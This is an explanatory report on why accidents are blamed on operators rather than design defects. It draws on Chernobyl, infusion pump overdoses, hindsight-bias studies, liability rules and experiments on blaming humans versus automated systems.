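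INSAG made no attempt to develop alternatives to the Soviet explanation of Chernobyl. Western nuclear professionals also had a reason to welcome that explanation, because they wanted to reassure the public that no such accident could happen at home. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they stressed how different the RBMK was from their own reactors and endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error.

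The explanation began to fail when Western analysts tried to reproduce the power surge on computers. Some found that steam alone did not produce a surge that matched the published one, so they proposed the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference, which opened on 28 September 1987, about 17 months after the explosion and nearly four years after the measurements at Ignalina.

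By then a Soviet court had tried the staff. In July 1987 it sentenced plant director Viktor Bryukhanov, chief engineer Nikolai Fomin, and deputy chief engineer Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test, to ten years each. Three other men received shorter sentences, and no designer stood trial alongside the staff.

### What the operators could have known

In 1992, INSAG still considered some of the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". When they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think. They also left the rods where they would have worked badly in an emergency even without the graphite flaw. The 1991 commission likewise concluded that staff mistakes had started the accident and that design defects had made it a disaster.

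Dyatlov rejected even the revised version. In Nuclear Engineering International, he disputed the claim that running so many pumps had brought the water entering the core close to boiling. He had an obvious personal interest, but the physics of the last minute is still uncertain. INSAG itself said that the trigger for the final surge might never be known for certain, and that a known defect capable of destroying a reactor was inexcusable whatever set off the surge.

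How much blame the operators deserve depends partly on what they could have found out. The panel at Three Mile Island was misleading, but itDisplayed the pressure and temperature, and the supervisor who arrived at the end of the night worked out that the valve might be open. An exceptional crew might have realised this sooner. Chernobyl's reactivity margin was harder to follow because the equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes each time, and no alarm sounded if the margin fell too low. Even so, the operators knew that there was a minimum margin and that withdrawing rods reduced the margin.

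No instrument could have shown the Chernobyl operators the flaw in the control rods. They believed the reactivity margin was there to help them keep the power even across the core, and nobody had told them that a low margin could make the shutdown button dangerous. A better display would have helped them obey the margin rule, but only the designers could have told them about that danger.

Soviet engineers later dealt with both problems by displaying the margin in RBMK control rooms and replacing the rods with ones that no longer left a column of water beneath them.

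## What changed when infusion pump errors stopped being treated as nurses' errors?

Investigators began giving the same pumps and labels to other nurses, and some of those nurses made the same mistakes. Hospitals then changed their labels and equipment, and regulators began asking manufacturers to test pumps this way before selling them. These changes prevented some errors, but patients still die when somebody programs a pump wrongly.

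An infusion pump pushes a liquid, such as a painkiller or a chemotherapy drug, into a patient's body at a set rate. It is more precise than giving fluids by hand, and according to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010), pumps have reduced medication errors. But doctors often order a weight of drug, and a pump moves a volume of liquid. Somebody has to convert one to the other:

rate (mL per hour) = dose (mg) / (concentration (mg per mL) × duration (hours))

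A mistake in any of these numbers produces the wrong rate, which the pump then delivers very accurately.

### Four days' medicine in four hours

In July 2006 the Cross Cancer Institute in Edmonton, Alberta, was treating Denise Melanson for nasal passage cancer that Medical News Today describes as advanced but treatable. On 31 July a nurse connected her to a portable pump with a four-day supply of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, and she left the clinic. That evening the pump beeped and she found the bag empty. Her doctors had no antidote, and she died on 22 August, aged 43.

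A newspaper article that month had the title "We cannot eliminate human error". The institute asked ISMP Canada, a non-profit organisation that studies medication errors, to investigate. ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) makes it possible to follow the sum. The doctor had ordered 5,250 mg over four days, and the solution contained 45.57 mg per mL:

5,250 / 45.57 ≈ 115 mL

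115 / 96 hours ≈ 1.2 mL per hour

The nurse divided the dose by four days and then by the concentration, but forgot to divide by 24 hours. The answer was 28.8, which is the number of millilitres per day, and the nurse entered it as millilitres per hour. Several things could have exposed the mistake:

| Possible check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy label | It displayed the rate per 24 hours, 28.8 mL, more prominently than the hourly rate, which was in brackets. The wrong answer therefore matched a number on the bag |
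| The first nurse's experience | The nurse was new to the unit and had never given a four-day fluorouracil infusion. For other drugs there, 28.8 mL an hour was not unusual |
| The second nurse | This nurse stopped on the way to another task, could not find a calculator, and did the sum mentally and on scrap paper |
| The pump's menus | "mL" meant millilitres per hour, and "container size" meant the volume to deliver |
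| The pump's safeguards | It had no dose limits to block the entry, and it did not display how long the infusion would last |

If the pump had displayed "4 hours", either nurse could have spotted the problem without redoing the calculation. A pharmacist had also miscalculated when first reviewing the order, but a technician caught the mistake because the pharmacy computer produced a different volume. The nurses had no independent figure to check their calculation against.

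ISMP Canada's testers then took the same model of pump and a copy of the label to a clinic in Ontario, where five experienced nurses who had not used this pump before tried the task. Three of them entered wrong data. One entered 28.8 mL an hour and confirmed it when an assistant, playing the second nurse, asked whether it was correct. She confirmed it again when the tester asked whether that rate made sense for a four-day infusion. Two nurses who had struggled with the pump did not criticize its design afterwards, so a lack of user complaints is poor evidence that a device is safe.

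One in five is a very rough estimate, and the data fit a true rate from under 1% to about 70%. But if only one nurse in 100 were prone to this mistake, the chance of seeing it in five tries would have been about 5%. The test makes it hard to believe that Melanson died because of an unusually careless nurse.

ISMP Canada also went through 231 incident reports and found seven earlier deaths from similar overdoses. In a 2003 report, a patient received four days' fluorouracil in four hours because staff confused two pumps with nearly identical names. In 2005, somebody programmed a pump to deliver 48 mL an hour instead of 2. That patient survived, possibly because they received only a third of the dose of another toxic drug. Both infusions ran 24 times too fast, as in Edmonton. The people setting up these pumps kept making the same mistake, like the pilots who kept misreading their altimeters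 by 1,000 feet, but information about the earlier cases was hard to find.

### What Alberta changed

The institute removed the 24-hour rate from its labels and added a brightly coloured label with the numbers needed to program the pump. It also kept patients at the clinic for an hour so that a nurse could check the settings a third time. The coloured label may have helped less than its designers hoped. When an observer watched two nurses set up and check a pump there, neither seemed to read it.

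*Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident* (Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, 2007) reports that the Alberta Cancer Board went further and decided to use elastomeric pumps for all fluorouracil treatments. These pumps squeeze the drug out of a stretchy balloon at a rate built into the device, so there is no keypad on which someone could type the wrong rate.

However, someone can still pick up the wrong pump. One of the seven earlier deaths happened this way in 2000, when staff put fluorouracil in a pump that ran at 175 mL an hour instead of 2. ISMP Canada's *Selection of Incorrect Medication Pump Leads to Chemotherapy Overdose* (2015) describes another patient who received chemotherapy too fast from an elastomeric pump. Programming errors also continued elsewhere. Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) reports that a wrongly programmed electronic pump gave a young patient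 4,500 mg of fluorouracil within two hours instead of over 46 hours.

### The painkiller pump with a low starting value

A patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump lets patients give themselves small doses of a painkiller by pressing a button, up to a set limit. Kim Vicente, an engineer at the University of Toronto, had been studying one model, Abbott's Lifecare 4100, with colleagues since 1992. The pump needed the drug's concentration to release the right volume. In *Point-Counterpoint on PCA Pump Safety*, Vicente (2000) objected that the first concentration shown on the screen in two of the pump's three configurations was the minimum, 0.1 mg per mL. Hospitals commonly used morphine at 1 or 5 mg per mL, so if a nurse accepted the first value by mistake, the patient could receive 10 or 50 times the intended dose.

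A related error probably killed a 19-year-old woman after a Caesarean section. No cassette of 1 mg per mL morphine was available, so a nurse loaded one containing 5 mg per mL, but the pump apparently remained set to 1. Each 2 mg dose was therefore really 10 mg. A limit of 30 mg in four hours gave no protection, because the pump counted one milligram for every five it delivered. About an hour before the woman was pronounced dead, another nurse saw a total of 20 mg on the display, when the true total was about 100 mg. The nurse who had programmed the pump had a spotless record and programmed such pumps at least 50 times a year. This explanation is not certain, because the hospital kept the pump in use and no record of the doses survived, but it fits the five-to-one ratio exactly.

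Abbott wrote in 1997 that a successful PCA programme depended on well-educated staff. Vicente agreed that training was necessary, but argued that trained and attentive people still make mistakes. He added that pressing a button does not prove somebody has read the screen.

At Abbott's request, another human-factors specialist, Andre (2000), replied in *Human Factors Consultant Rebuts PCA Pump Danger Charges*. He accepted Vicente's points about human error but argued that changing the starting value would not help much, because nurses could still enter the wrong number, as they seemed to have done in two of the reported cases. On the pump as Abbott shipped it, nurses using 5 mg per mL morphine had learned to reject the first option and accept the second. Andre warned that if Abbott reversed the order, this habit would cause errors in cases that had been routine.

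The argument about habit is a good reason to introduce a new design carefully, but not to keep the old one forever. The argument about wrong numbers doesn't account for how much the direction of an error matters. If the starting value is high and a nurse accepts it by mistake, the patient gets too little morphine and is likely to complain of pain. If it is low, the same mistake gives the patient too much morphine, and they may stop breathing. Andre also thought it almost impossible for a manufacturer to design the error away, because somebody always had to enter the concentration, but Abbott later sold a PCA pump that read it from a bar code.

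The Toronto group built a simpler interface and tested it against a simulation of the old one. In one experiment, 12 student nurses did six programming tasks with each version. They worked faster, reported less mental effort and made fewer errors with the new interface. The evidence on errors was fairly weak because the difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a change in a single direction. A later experiment used professional nurses and a design that cut the maximum number of screens from 27 to 12. The researchers concluded that such a redesign might virtually eliminate mistakes in entering the concentration. *Graphical user interface simplifies infusion pump programming* separately found fewer errors when anaesthesia residents tested a redesigned syringe pump. These were simulations, so they are better evidence that design affects error rates than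 of how many lives a new design would save.

### How many patients died?

In 2003 the Toronto researchers estimated how many deaths programming errors with the Abbott pump had caused between 1988 and 2000. They found between five and eight reported deaths, depending on how many reports described the same case. Earlier research had found that hospitals reported only 1.2% to 7.7% of adverse events, so they divided by those rates:

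lowest estimate: 5 / 0.077 ≈ 65 deaths

highest estimate: 8 / 0.012 ≈ 667 deaths

Abbott said that 22 million patients had used the pump, which put the risk between about 1 in 338,800 and 1 in 33,000.

The tenfold range comes mostly from the reporting rates, which may not apply here because they covered adverse events in general. Hospitals may well report deaths more reliably than less serious injuries. If they had reported half of the deaths, the true number would be only 10 to 16. But an investigator who does not suspect the pump may attribute an overdose to something else. Hundreds of deaths are possible, but the evidence firmly supports only a handful.

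### The FDA stops working case by case

In October 1995, the FDA received a report of a death from a concentration error with the Abbott pump. It did not announce a programme to improve infusion pumps in general until April 2010. In the previous five years, it had received about 56,000 adverse event reports, and manufacturers had carried out 87 recalls, 14 of them in the most serious class.

About 1% of the reports concerned deaths, 34% serious injuries and 62% malfunctions, according to the FDA's *Letter to Infusion Pump Manufacturers*. One per cent of 56,000 reports is 560, which fits the "more than 500 deaths" in Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). The Associated Press reported more than 700 (Stobbe, *FDA stepping up oversight of drug pumps*, 2010), which would also round to 1%. None of these figures establishes that a pump caused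 each death.

Some of the faults could make a nurse look careless. One pump had a "key bounce", which sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two zeros. That can multiply a dose by ten, and anyone reading the settings afterwards would naturally assume the nurse had typed an extra zero. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, which differ by a factor of 2.2.

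The FDA accepted that users' mistakes had caused some of the events, but said that many others were related to poor design and engineering, which could cause harm directly or "contribute to user error". It did not count how many reports of user error had a design fault behind them, so the finding is a judgement about a pattern. The agency also admitted that responding to failures one at a time had been inadequate. It proposed that manufacturers test pumps in the settings where people would use them, and offered to analyse pump software before manufacturers applied to sell a new model.

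### What a manufacturer now has to test

IEC 62366 is the international standard for making medical devices usable. In outline, it requires a manufacturer to:

1. Describe who will use the device, for what purpose and in what surroundings.
2. Identify the use errors that people could foreseeably make and the harm each could cause.
3. Design the controls and displays to reduce those risks, testing early versions and revising them.
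4. Test the final design with representative users, concentrating on tasks where an error could cause serious harm.

FDA guidance from 2016 recommends testing devices with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Under the guidance, manufacturers should investigate why participants made serious errors, and should not rely on training or instructions if a better design could reduce the risk.

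Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If one nurse in ten makes a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 will make it is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%

If only one user in 100 makes the error, the chance that the test reveals it falls to about 14%. A pump can therefore pass the test and still have a flaw that kills people once hospitals have used the pump millions of times, so hospital reports remain essential.

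### Dose limits and overrides

"Smart" pumps contain a drug library with limits for each drug. If a nurse exceeds a soft limit, the pump displays a warning that the nurse can override. A hard limit stops the infusion from starting. A suitable hard limit would probably have saved Melanson, because her infusion was 24 times too fast. It would not have saved the woman with the morphine cassette, because her dose looked normal at the pump's concentration setting.

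The evidence on whether smart pumps reduce harm is mixed. In a hospital project published by AHRQ (2024), an American government agency for healthcare research, staff tested the pumps for usability before introducing them, and medication administration errors then fell. The project also dealt with bar-code checks on medicines, so the pumps may not account for the whole drop. In a controlled trial at a Boston hospital, published in 2005, smart pumps did not significantly reduce serious medication errors among heart-surgery patients. Nurses there had bypassed the drug library in about a quarter of infusions.

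Canadian researchers found that clinicians at most institutions often ignored or overrode soft limits. Therac-25 operators had also learned to dismiss frequent warnings. A hospital can replace soft limits with hard ones, but hard limits that are too tight will block unusual doses that some patients need.

Pumps also still malfunction. In 2020 the manufacturer BD recalled about 774,000 Alaris pumps, largely because of software faults, and it did not get clearance for an updated version until 2023. In 2025 Baxter warned hospitals that its new Novum IQ pump could deliver too little medicine. ISMP Canada (2021) analysed five years of incidents with portable pumps after receiving several reports of severe harm or death. Nobody can tell from such reports whether pumps have become safer without knowing how many infusions patients received.

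### A nurse on trial

ISMP Canada did not name the Edmonton nurses or recommend punishing them. By contrast, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, faced a criminal trial for a drug error involving an automated medicine cabinet, not a pump. In December 2017 a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, needed the sedative Versed before a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into the cabinet, which listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She used an override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Murphey died. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge gave her three years' probation.

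The case against Vaught was stronger than any case against the Edmonton nurses would have been. The vial's cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent, and she had to mix the drug from powder, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. But she had reported her mistake, and she said that nurses at the hospital used overrides routinely. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital. Makers of these cabinets have since offered software that requires five letters for such a search, and typing "VERSE" would not have brought up vecuronium.

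## Why is the operator blamed first, and how much does that finding prove?

Operators usually act last before an accident, and other people can see what they did. Evidence about the design takes longer to find, and the manufacturer often holds it. Hindsight, the habits of investigators and the rules on damages also encourage people to blame the operator. A finding of operator error can be true but provide almost no evidence about the design, unless somebody tested the design first.

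### Visible acts and hidden designs

The operator's act tends to leave a trace that anyone can understand, such as a lever in the wrong position or a wrong rate on a pump. The designer made the relevant decision years earlier and somewhere else. A GM engineer approved a weak switch long before Candice Anderson hit a tree, but the police at the roadside could see only that her car had crashed and left no skid marks.

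Machine records can make this worse. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on how design causes errors, notes that a device may mishandle a user's correction and then log the result as what the user asked for. An investigator who trusts the log will blame the user for the device's error.

The manufacturer also has the drawings, the test results and other users' complaints, while each victim sees only one case. Suppose a flaw in a pump kills one patient in 100,000. A hospital that uses the pump on 2,000 patients a year would expect one such death every 50 years, and its staff would reasonably look for something unusual about the nurse. A manufacturer whose pumps are used on 2 million patients a year would expect 20 such deaths a year and could compare them if hospitals reported them.

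### Hindsight

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34%. Those whose text said the British had won put it at 57%.

Experts show a closely related bias. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues published a study in which 112 anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases of harm to patients. Each case had two versions that described identical care, one ending in a temporary injury and the other in a permanent one. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

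Knowing the outcome can make organisations look careless too. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter to prevent a flood. Of the people asked to decide before any flood, 24% thought it should. Among those who knew that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent. Telling people to beware of hindsight made no significant difference.

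So hindsight makes whoever is under examination look careless, and operators suffer most because investigators usually examine them first. It can also mislead people judging designers. Bert Dunn's memo about Davis-Besse looks like an unmistakable warning now, but his colleagues received it among many other memos about problems that never hurt anyone.

### Where investigators stop

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigation has to stop somewhere, and *Unreliable numbers* names the operator as the typical stopping place. A practical reason is that people tend to stop at the first cause they can do something about. A hospital, for example, can retrain a nurse this week but can't redesign a pump, and police who can charge a driver have no power to recall a car.

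Training also affects who gets blamed. Barry Strauch, who ran the NTSB's Human Performance Division, told MIT News that before the division was created in 1983, people often assumed that errors came from not following procedures. *Safer Systems*, a paper on safety training, reports that safety specialists in the 1970s mostly looked for an uncontrolled release of energy, and from the 1980s increasingly pointed to what people had done wrong. Holden (2009), in *People or systems?*, observes that students now learn to look for many interacting causes, yet person-centred approaches still prevail in safety management.

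A coding rule can determine in advance where the search for causes stops, as it did for NHTSA's 94% figure. NHTSA quietly removed the figure from its materials within days of Jennifer Homendy's criticism, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

Looking only for a broken part also leads to blaming the operator. Kroll and colleagues note that many accidents happen when everything in a system works as intended. An inspection then finds nothing wrong with the machine, which leaves the person using it as the only suspect.

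### What the operator's fault is worth in court

A manufacturer can save a lot of money by proving that an injured user was partly at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain the main American rules. Under comparative negligence, a court reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing. A common compromise cuts off compensation once the victim's share reaches 50%.

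If a driver with a $100,000 loss sues a manufacturer, and nobody else is at fault, the driver receives:

| Driver's share of the fault | Comparative negligence | 50% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $99,000 | $99,000 | $0 |
| 49% | $51,000 | $51,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |

Under the 50% bar, raising the driver's share of fault from 49% to 50% saves the manufacturer $51,000, so a misuse defence can be worth making even if it is only partly true. The manufacturer may still gain when the operator is not the victim, as with a nurse. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the manufacturer pays less for each point of fault shifted to the hospital.

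States differ in how far they apply these rules to claims over defective products, so the table illustrates the incentive but doesn't predict what a court would award. The defence can still be true when a company has a financial incentive to make it. Audi had a financial incentive to say that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal, and that was probably true of most of them.

### The moral crumple zone

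Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) brings several of these causes together. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, simply because of how people build, certify and report on such systems.

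Certification is her best example. Under American rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers the handover itself, so when the handover is the problem, only the pilot can officially have failed. A federal regulation also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

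She then traces how the press covered particular accidents. Less than two weeks after Three Mile Island, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. An Associated Press story a month later mentioned the badly designed control rooms only at the end. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the first headlines were about the car. Coverage shifted within days, after video showed the safety driver looking down and the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months after the crash, NTSB investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking, had been off while Uber's software was driving.

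Elish limits her claim to how the public sees blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She adds that not every automated system has a moral crumple zone, and offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. The *New York Times* attributed the machine's overdoses to a "Computer Mistake" in a June 1986 headline. She thinks the operators escaped blame partly because the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry, and partly because the operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned.

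That suggests operators are most at risk of blame when the news breaks immediately and they could, at least in theory, have stepped in. But publicity can't be essential, because Candice Anderson took the blame for her crash even though it was not a national story when she pleaded guilty. A larger difficulty is that "moral crumple zone" applies only to someone who had little control, and an investigator has to establish that first. A driver who presses the accelerator in a car park and hits a wall isn't a moral crumple zone if the car responded correctly to the pedal.

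### Do people blame the human or the machine?

Awad and Levine (2020) tested this with colleagues in five experiments. Participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver who is supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either can be a human or a machine. In the most important version, the main driver fails to steer away and the second driver fails to step in, so both are at fault. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100.

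| Study | Participants analysed | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description of the crash | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | The same | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | A dilemma, in which the car must kill either one person or five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the United States | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 points |

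Participants seemed to blame a machine less when it shared the driving with a human. When both drivers were machines, participants gave each about 68 points of blame. A machine that made the same mistake alongside a human got 57 as the main driver and 53 as the second. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver heavily whether it was a human or a machine, so the lower scores were not due to general leniency towards machines.

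Acting last had no consistent effect on blame. In the second study, the last driver to act got about seven points less blame than the other driver, and in the other studies the difference was under two points in either direction. So acting last may matter mainly because it leads investigators to the operator, and less because people think the last act deserves more blame.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that when a fully automated car failed to avoid a pedestrian, participants still gave the person inside about 33 points, although that person had no part in the driving. They also gave the maker of an ordinary car about 36 points for a human driver's mistake. People seem to assign some blame to anyone connected with a crash, so not every point an operator receives reflects a belief that he did something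 wrong.

Awad and Levine's team expect juries to let carmakers off too lightly when both drivers err. The national sample supports this only weakly, since a gap of 2.6 points, roughly 69 against 66, is unlikely to decide many lawsuits. The fourth and fifth studies both used newspaper-style articles, so most of the fall from 10.7 points to 2.6 probably comes from the change in participants. All the crashes were also hypothetical, and a real jury would hear lawyers and experts for both sides.

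Other researchers have found the opposite. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. They also cite work by Lima and others, whose respondents held both the users and the developers of a machine responsible but expected the developers to pay more. The result seems to depend on the comparison people make, since a machine judged on its own may get more blame than a human would, but less than a human who shares the blame with it.

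In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on how people reassign blame they first give to an AI system. An American court can't hold such a system liable, so jurors have to place any fault with a person or a company. The 199 mock jurors each read two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as the deletion of business files, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then divided it again without the AI.

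Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69, or 36%, blamed the AI in at least one. What happened to that blame depends on how one counts it. Take a juror who starts with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI:

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes over all the AI's blame | 10% | 55% | 35% |
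| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| One participant's actual answer | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Compared with the first row, some of the AI's blame shifted to the victim or the user in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, and compared with the second row, it shifted in 27%.

The 73% figure depends on the assumption that the company should take on all of the AI's blame, a moral and legal position that a juror could reasonably reject. In two of the stories, the researchers deliberately gave the company no part in causing the harm, so it made sense to move the blame elsewhere. But those stories accounted for only about a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI, so they can't explain most of the shift. The 27% figure is safer, and it still means that about one time in four, removing the AI made the victim or the user look worse relative to the company.

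The same experiment tested whether jurors adjust their findings of fact to influence the damages. After learning a rule with a cut-off, such as the 50% bar, participants changed their answers enough to cross it in 10 of 258 cases (3.9%), compared with 2.3% in a group that learned only rules without cut-offs. The rules on damages give manufacturers a strong reason to argue that the user was at fault, but this evidence suggests they have little effect on whom jurors consider at fault.

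### Famous cases and ordinary ones

People remember the Therac-25, the GM switch and Chernobyl partly because the early explanation turned out to be wrong or badly incomplete. Few people write about accidents in which a driver pressed the wrong pedal and everybody agrees about it. Using the famous cases to estimate how often operators are blamed unfairly would therefore be like using a list of exonerations to estimate how often courts convict innocent people.

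Selection also works in the other direction, by hiding design defects. If investigators blame an operator and never discover the defect, the case stays in the records as operator error, as Anderson's would have if GM had not recalled the switch. Accident files also leave out operators who prevent accidents despite a bad design. *A Data-Driven Approach to Recognizing and Understanding Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, a NASA paper, warns that airlines and regulators collect a lot of data on failures and very little on what people do to keep flights safe, so they base design decisions on a small and unrepresentative sample.

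Systematic samples of accident reports are a better guide than famous cases, and they don't show investigators routinely stopping at the operator. Holloway and Johnson, of NASA and the University of Glasgow, examined major NTSB investigations of aviation, marine, rail, road, pipeline and hazardous-materials accidents. The reports cited organisational factors more often than simple human error. *Distribution of Causes in Selected US Aviation Accident Reports*, which covers 1996 to 2003, gives the investigators less support, because human error was the most common single cause. Many of those reports mentioned management and regulation, but more often as contributing factors.

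Official inquiries into British healthcare scandals seem even less inclined to blame individuals. *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors*, a review of the inquiries' reports, found that they usually attributed failures to how an organisation worked. They very rarely held one person responsible, even when the inquiry had set out to examine that person's wrongdoing.

These studies are good evidence against the claim that investigators always look for a scapegoat. But they cover final reports by well-funded investigators on serious events. The first explanation usually comes from a police officer, an employer or the manufacturer, and most accidents never get a second explanation. Organisational failings are also different from design defects, so an inquiry can criticise a hospital's staffing and training at length without anyone checking whether its pumps were confusing.

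NHTSA's inspections of Toyota's crash recorders are closer to a fair sample than the famous cases are, and they pointed to pedal errors almost every time. That proportion can't be assumed to hold for infusion pumps or airliners, but it helps correct the bias of a list made up of scandals.

### How much the finding should change your mind

Suppose that the design contributes to 40% of accidents with some type of machine. Investigators report operator error in 80% of those accidents, because the operator usually did something wrong as well. They also report it in 90% of the accidents where the design played no part. These numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. Out of 1,000 accidents:

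- The design contributed to 400, and investigators report operator error in 320 of them.
- The design did not contribute to 600, and investigators report operator error in 540 of them.

The chance that the design contributed, given a finding of operator error, is

320 / (320 + 540) ≈ 37%

The probability that the design was bad was 40% before the investigation, so the finding has barely changed it. This is true even if the investigators were right about the operator in all 860 cases, because operators make real mistakes nearly as often when the design is bad as when it is good.

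Now suppose that the investigators test the design, and give operator error as their explanation in only 30% of the accidents where the design contributed:

120 / (120 + 540) ≈ 18%

The finding now cuts the probability by more than half. The table extends this to investigations of other qualities:

| Share of design-related accidents that investigators put down to the operator | Chance that the design contributed, after a finding of operator error |
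|---|---|
| 90% | 40% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 5% | 4% |

In the top row, investigators are as likely to blame the operator when the design is at fault as when it isn't, so their finding is not evidence for or against a design fault.

The result also depends on how often the design contributes to accidents in the first place. If it contributed to only 10% of them, even the weaker investigation's finding of operator error would leave about a 9% chance that the design contributed. Someone with good reasons to trust a machine can keep trusting it after such a finding, but most of that trust should come from the earlier reasons.

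To judge a finding, it therefore helps to ask what the investigators would have found if the design had been bad. ISMP Canada's testers gave the same pump to other nurses, so they had a real chance of seeing whether others would make the same mistake. The researchers who tested the Audi's brakes could have discovered that the engine overpowered the brakes. By contrast, the AECL engineers learned very little from failing to reproduce the Tyler fault, because they were typing too slowly to trigger it.

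Repeating a weak investigation may add little evidence. Ten findings from the 80% investigation, all about the same design, would together lower the chance that the design was at fault from 40% to about 17% if they were independent. But investigators who use the same method will probably miss the same defect every time. The later Horizon convictions added almost no evidence that the software worked, because the courts had presumed that it did.

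## What brought the hidden defects to light?

Usually somebody outside the manufacturer found the defect by comparing several cases or reproducing the fault. When a single dramatic accident forced an official inquiry, the design's role often became known within months, but it could take seven to twenty years when people were harmed one at a time.

The table below compares how long the defects took to be acknowledged. Findings by courts and official inquiries count as acknowledgements. A question mark in brackets marks an entry that is incomplete or depends on a judgement call.

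| Technology | First known harm | First acknowledgement | Delay | Route that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime bomber controls | By 1943 (?) | 1943, an Army psychologist (?) | Unknown | Comparison with another aircraft |
| Three Mile Island control room | 28 March 1979 | October 1979, presidential commission | 7 months | Independent inquiry |
| Therac-25 software | 3 June 1985 | 15 April 1986, manufacturer | 10 months (3 if the switch repair counts) | Reproduction on demand |
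| Chernobyl control rods | 26 April 1986 (?) | September 1987, Soviet experts | 17 months (nearly 12 years from the Leningrad accident) | Foreign analysts' attempts to reproduce the surge |
| Audi 5000 pedal layout | By 1986 (?) | 1989, government study | More than 2 years (?) | Independent tests, which found no runaway defect |
| Airbus A320 descent display | 20 January 1992 | By 20 February 1992, regulator | 1 month | Official investigation (?) |
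| Firestone tyres | September 1993 | 9 August 2000, recall | Just under 7 years | Pooling of cases |
| Infusion pumps | By October 1995 (?) | April 2010, FDA | At least 14 years (?) | Pooling of cases |
| Horizon accounting software | About 1999 (?) | December 2019, High Court | About 20 years (?) | Lawsuit |
| GM ignition switch | 15 November 2004 | 7 February 2014, recall | 9 years 3 months | Lawsuit |
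| Toyota throttle software | September 2007 (?) | October 2013, jury verdict (?) | 6 years (?) | Lawsuit, though regulators confirmed no such defect |
| Air France 447 stall warning | 1 June 2009 | 2012, official report (?) | About 3 years (?) | Independent inquiry |
| Toyota floor mats | By August 2009 (?) | Recall (?) | Unknown | Physical evidence from a fatal crash |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 29 October 2018 | 4 April 2019, manufacturer | 5 months | Second similar accident |
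| Corvair handling | By 1965 (?) | None: the regulator cleared it in 1972 | None | Comparative tests |
| Tesla acceleration | By 2019 (?) | None: the regulator rejected a petition in 2021 | None | Vehicle logs |
| Air India 171 | 12 June 2025 | None so far | Open | Investigation still open |

When an airliner crashes or a reactor is damaged, there is one site to examine and an official body with a duty to explain what happened. GM's drivers, Firestone's customers and the sub-postmasters were scattered and mostly didn't know about each other. The Therac-25's victims were scattered too, and the defect behind the two Tyler accidents might have taken much longer to find if the same operator had not been at the console for both.

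An average of these delays would mean little, because the table can't include defects that nobody has ever acknowledged, and those would have the longest delays.

### What each kind of evidence adds

Pooling cases shows whether the people involved had anything in common besides the machine, and makes it harder for a manufacturer to treat each complaint as the only one. In March 1987, all the Therac-25's users met AECL and the American and Canadian authorities to review the six accidents. They drew up a ranked list of changes, and Leveson and Turner report that a Canadian official recalled the meeting reaching a consensus in one day. But a large number of complaints, like those about the Audi 5000, doesn't identify the fault.

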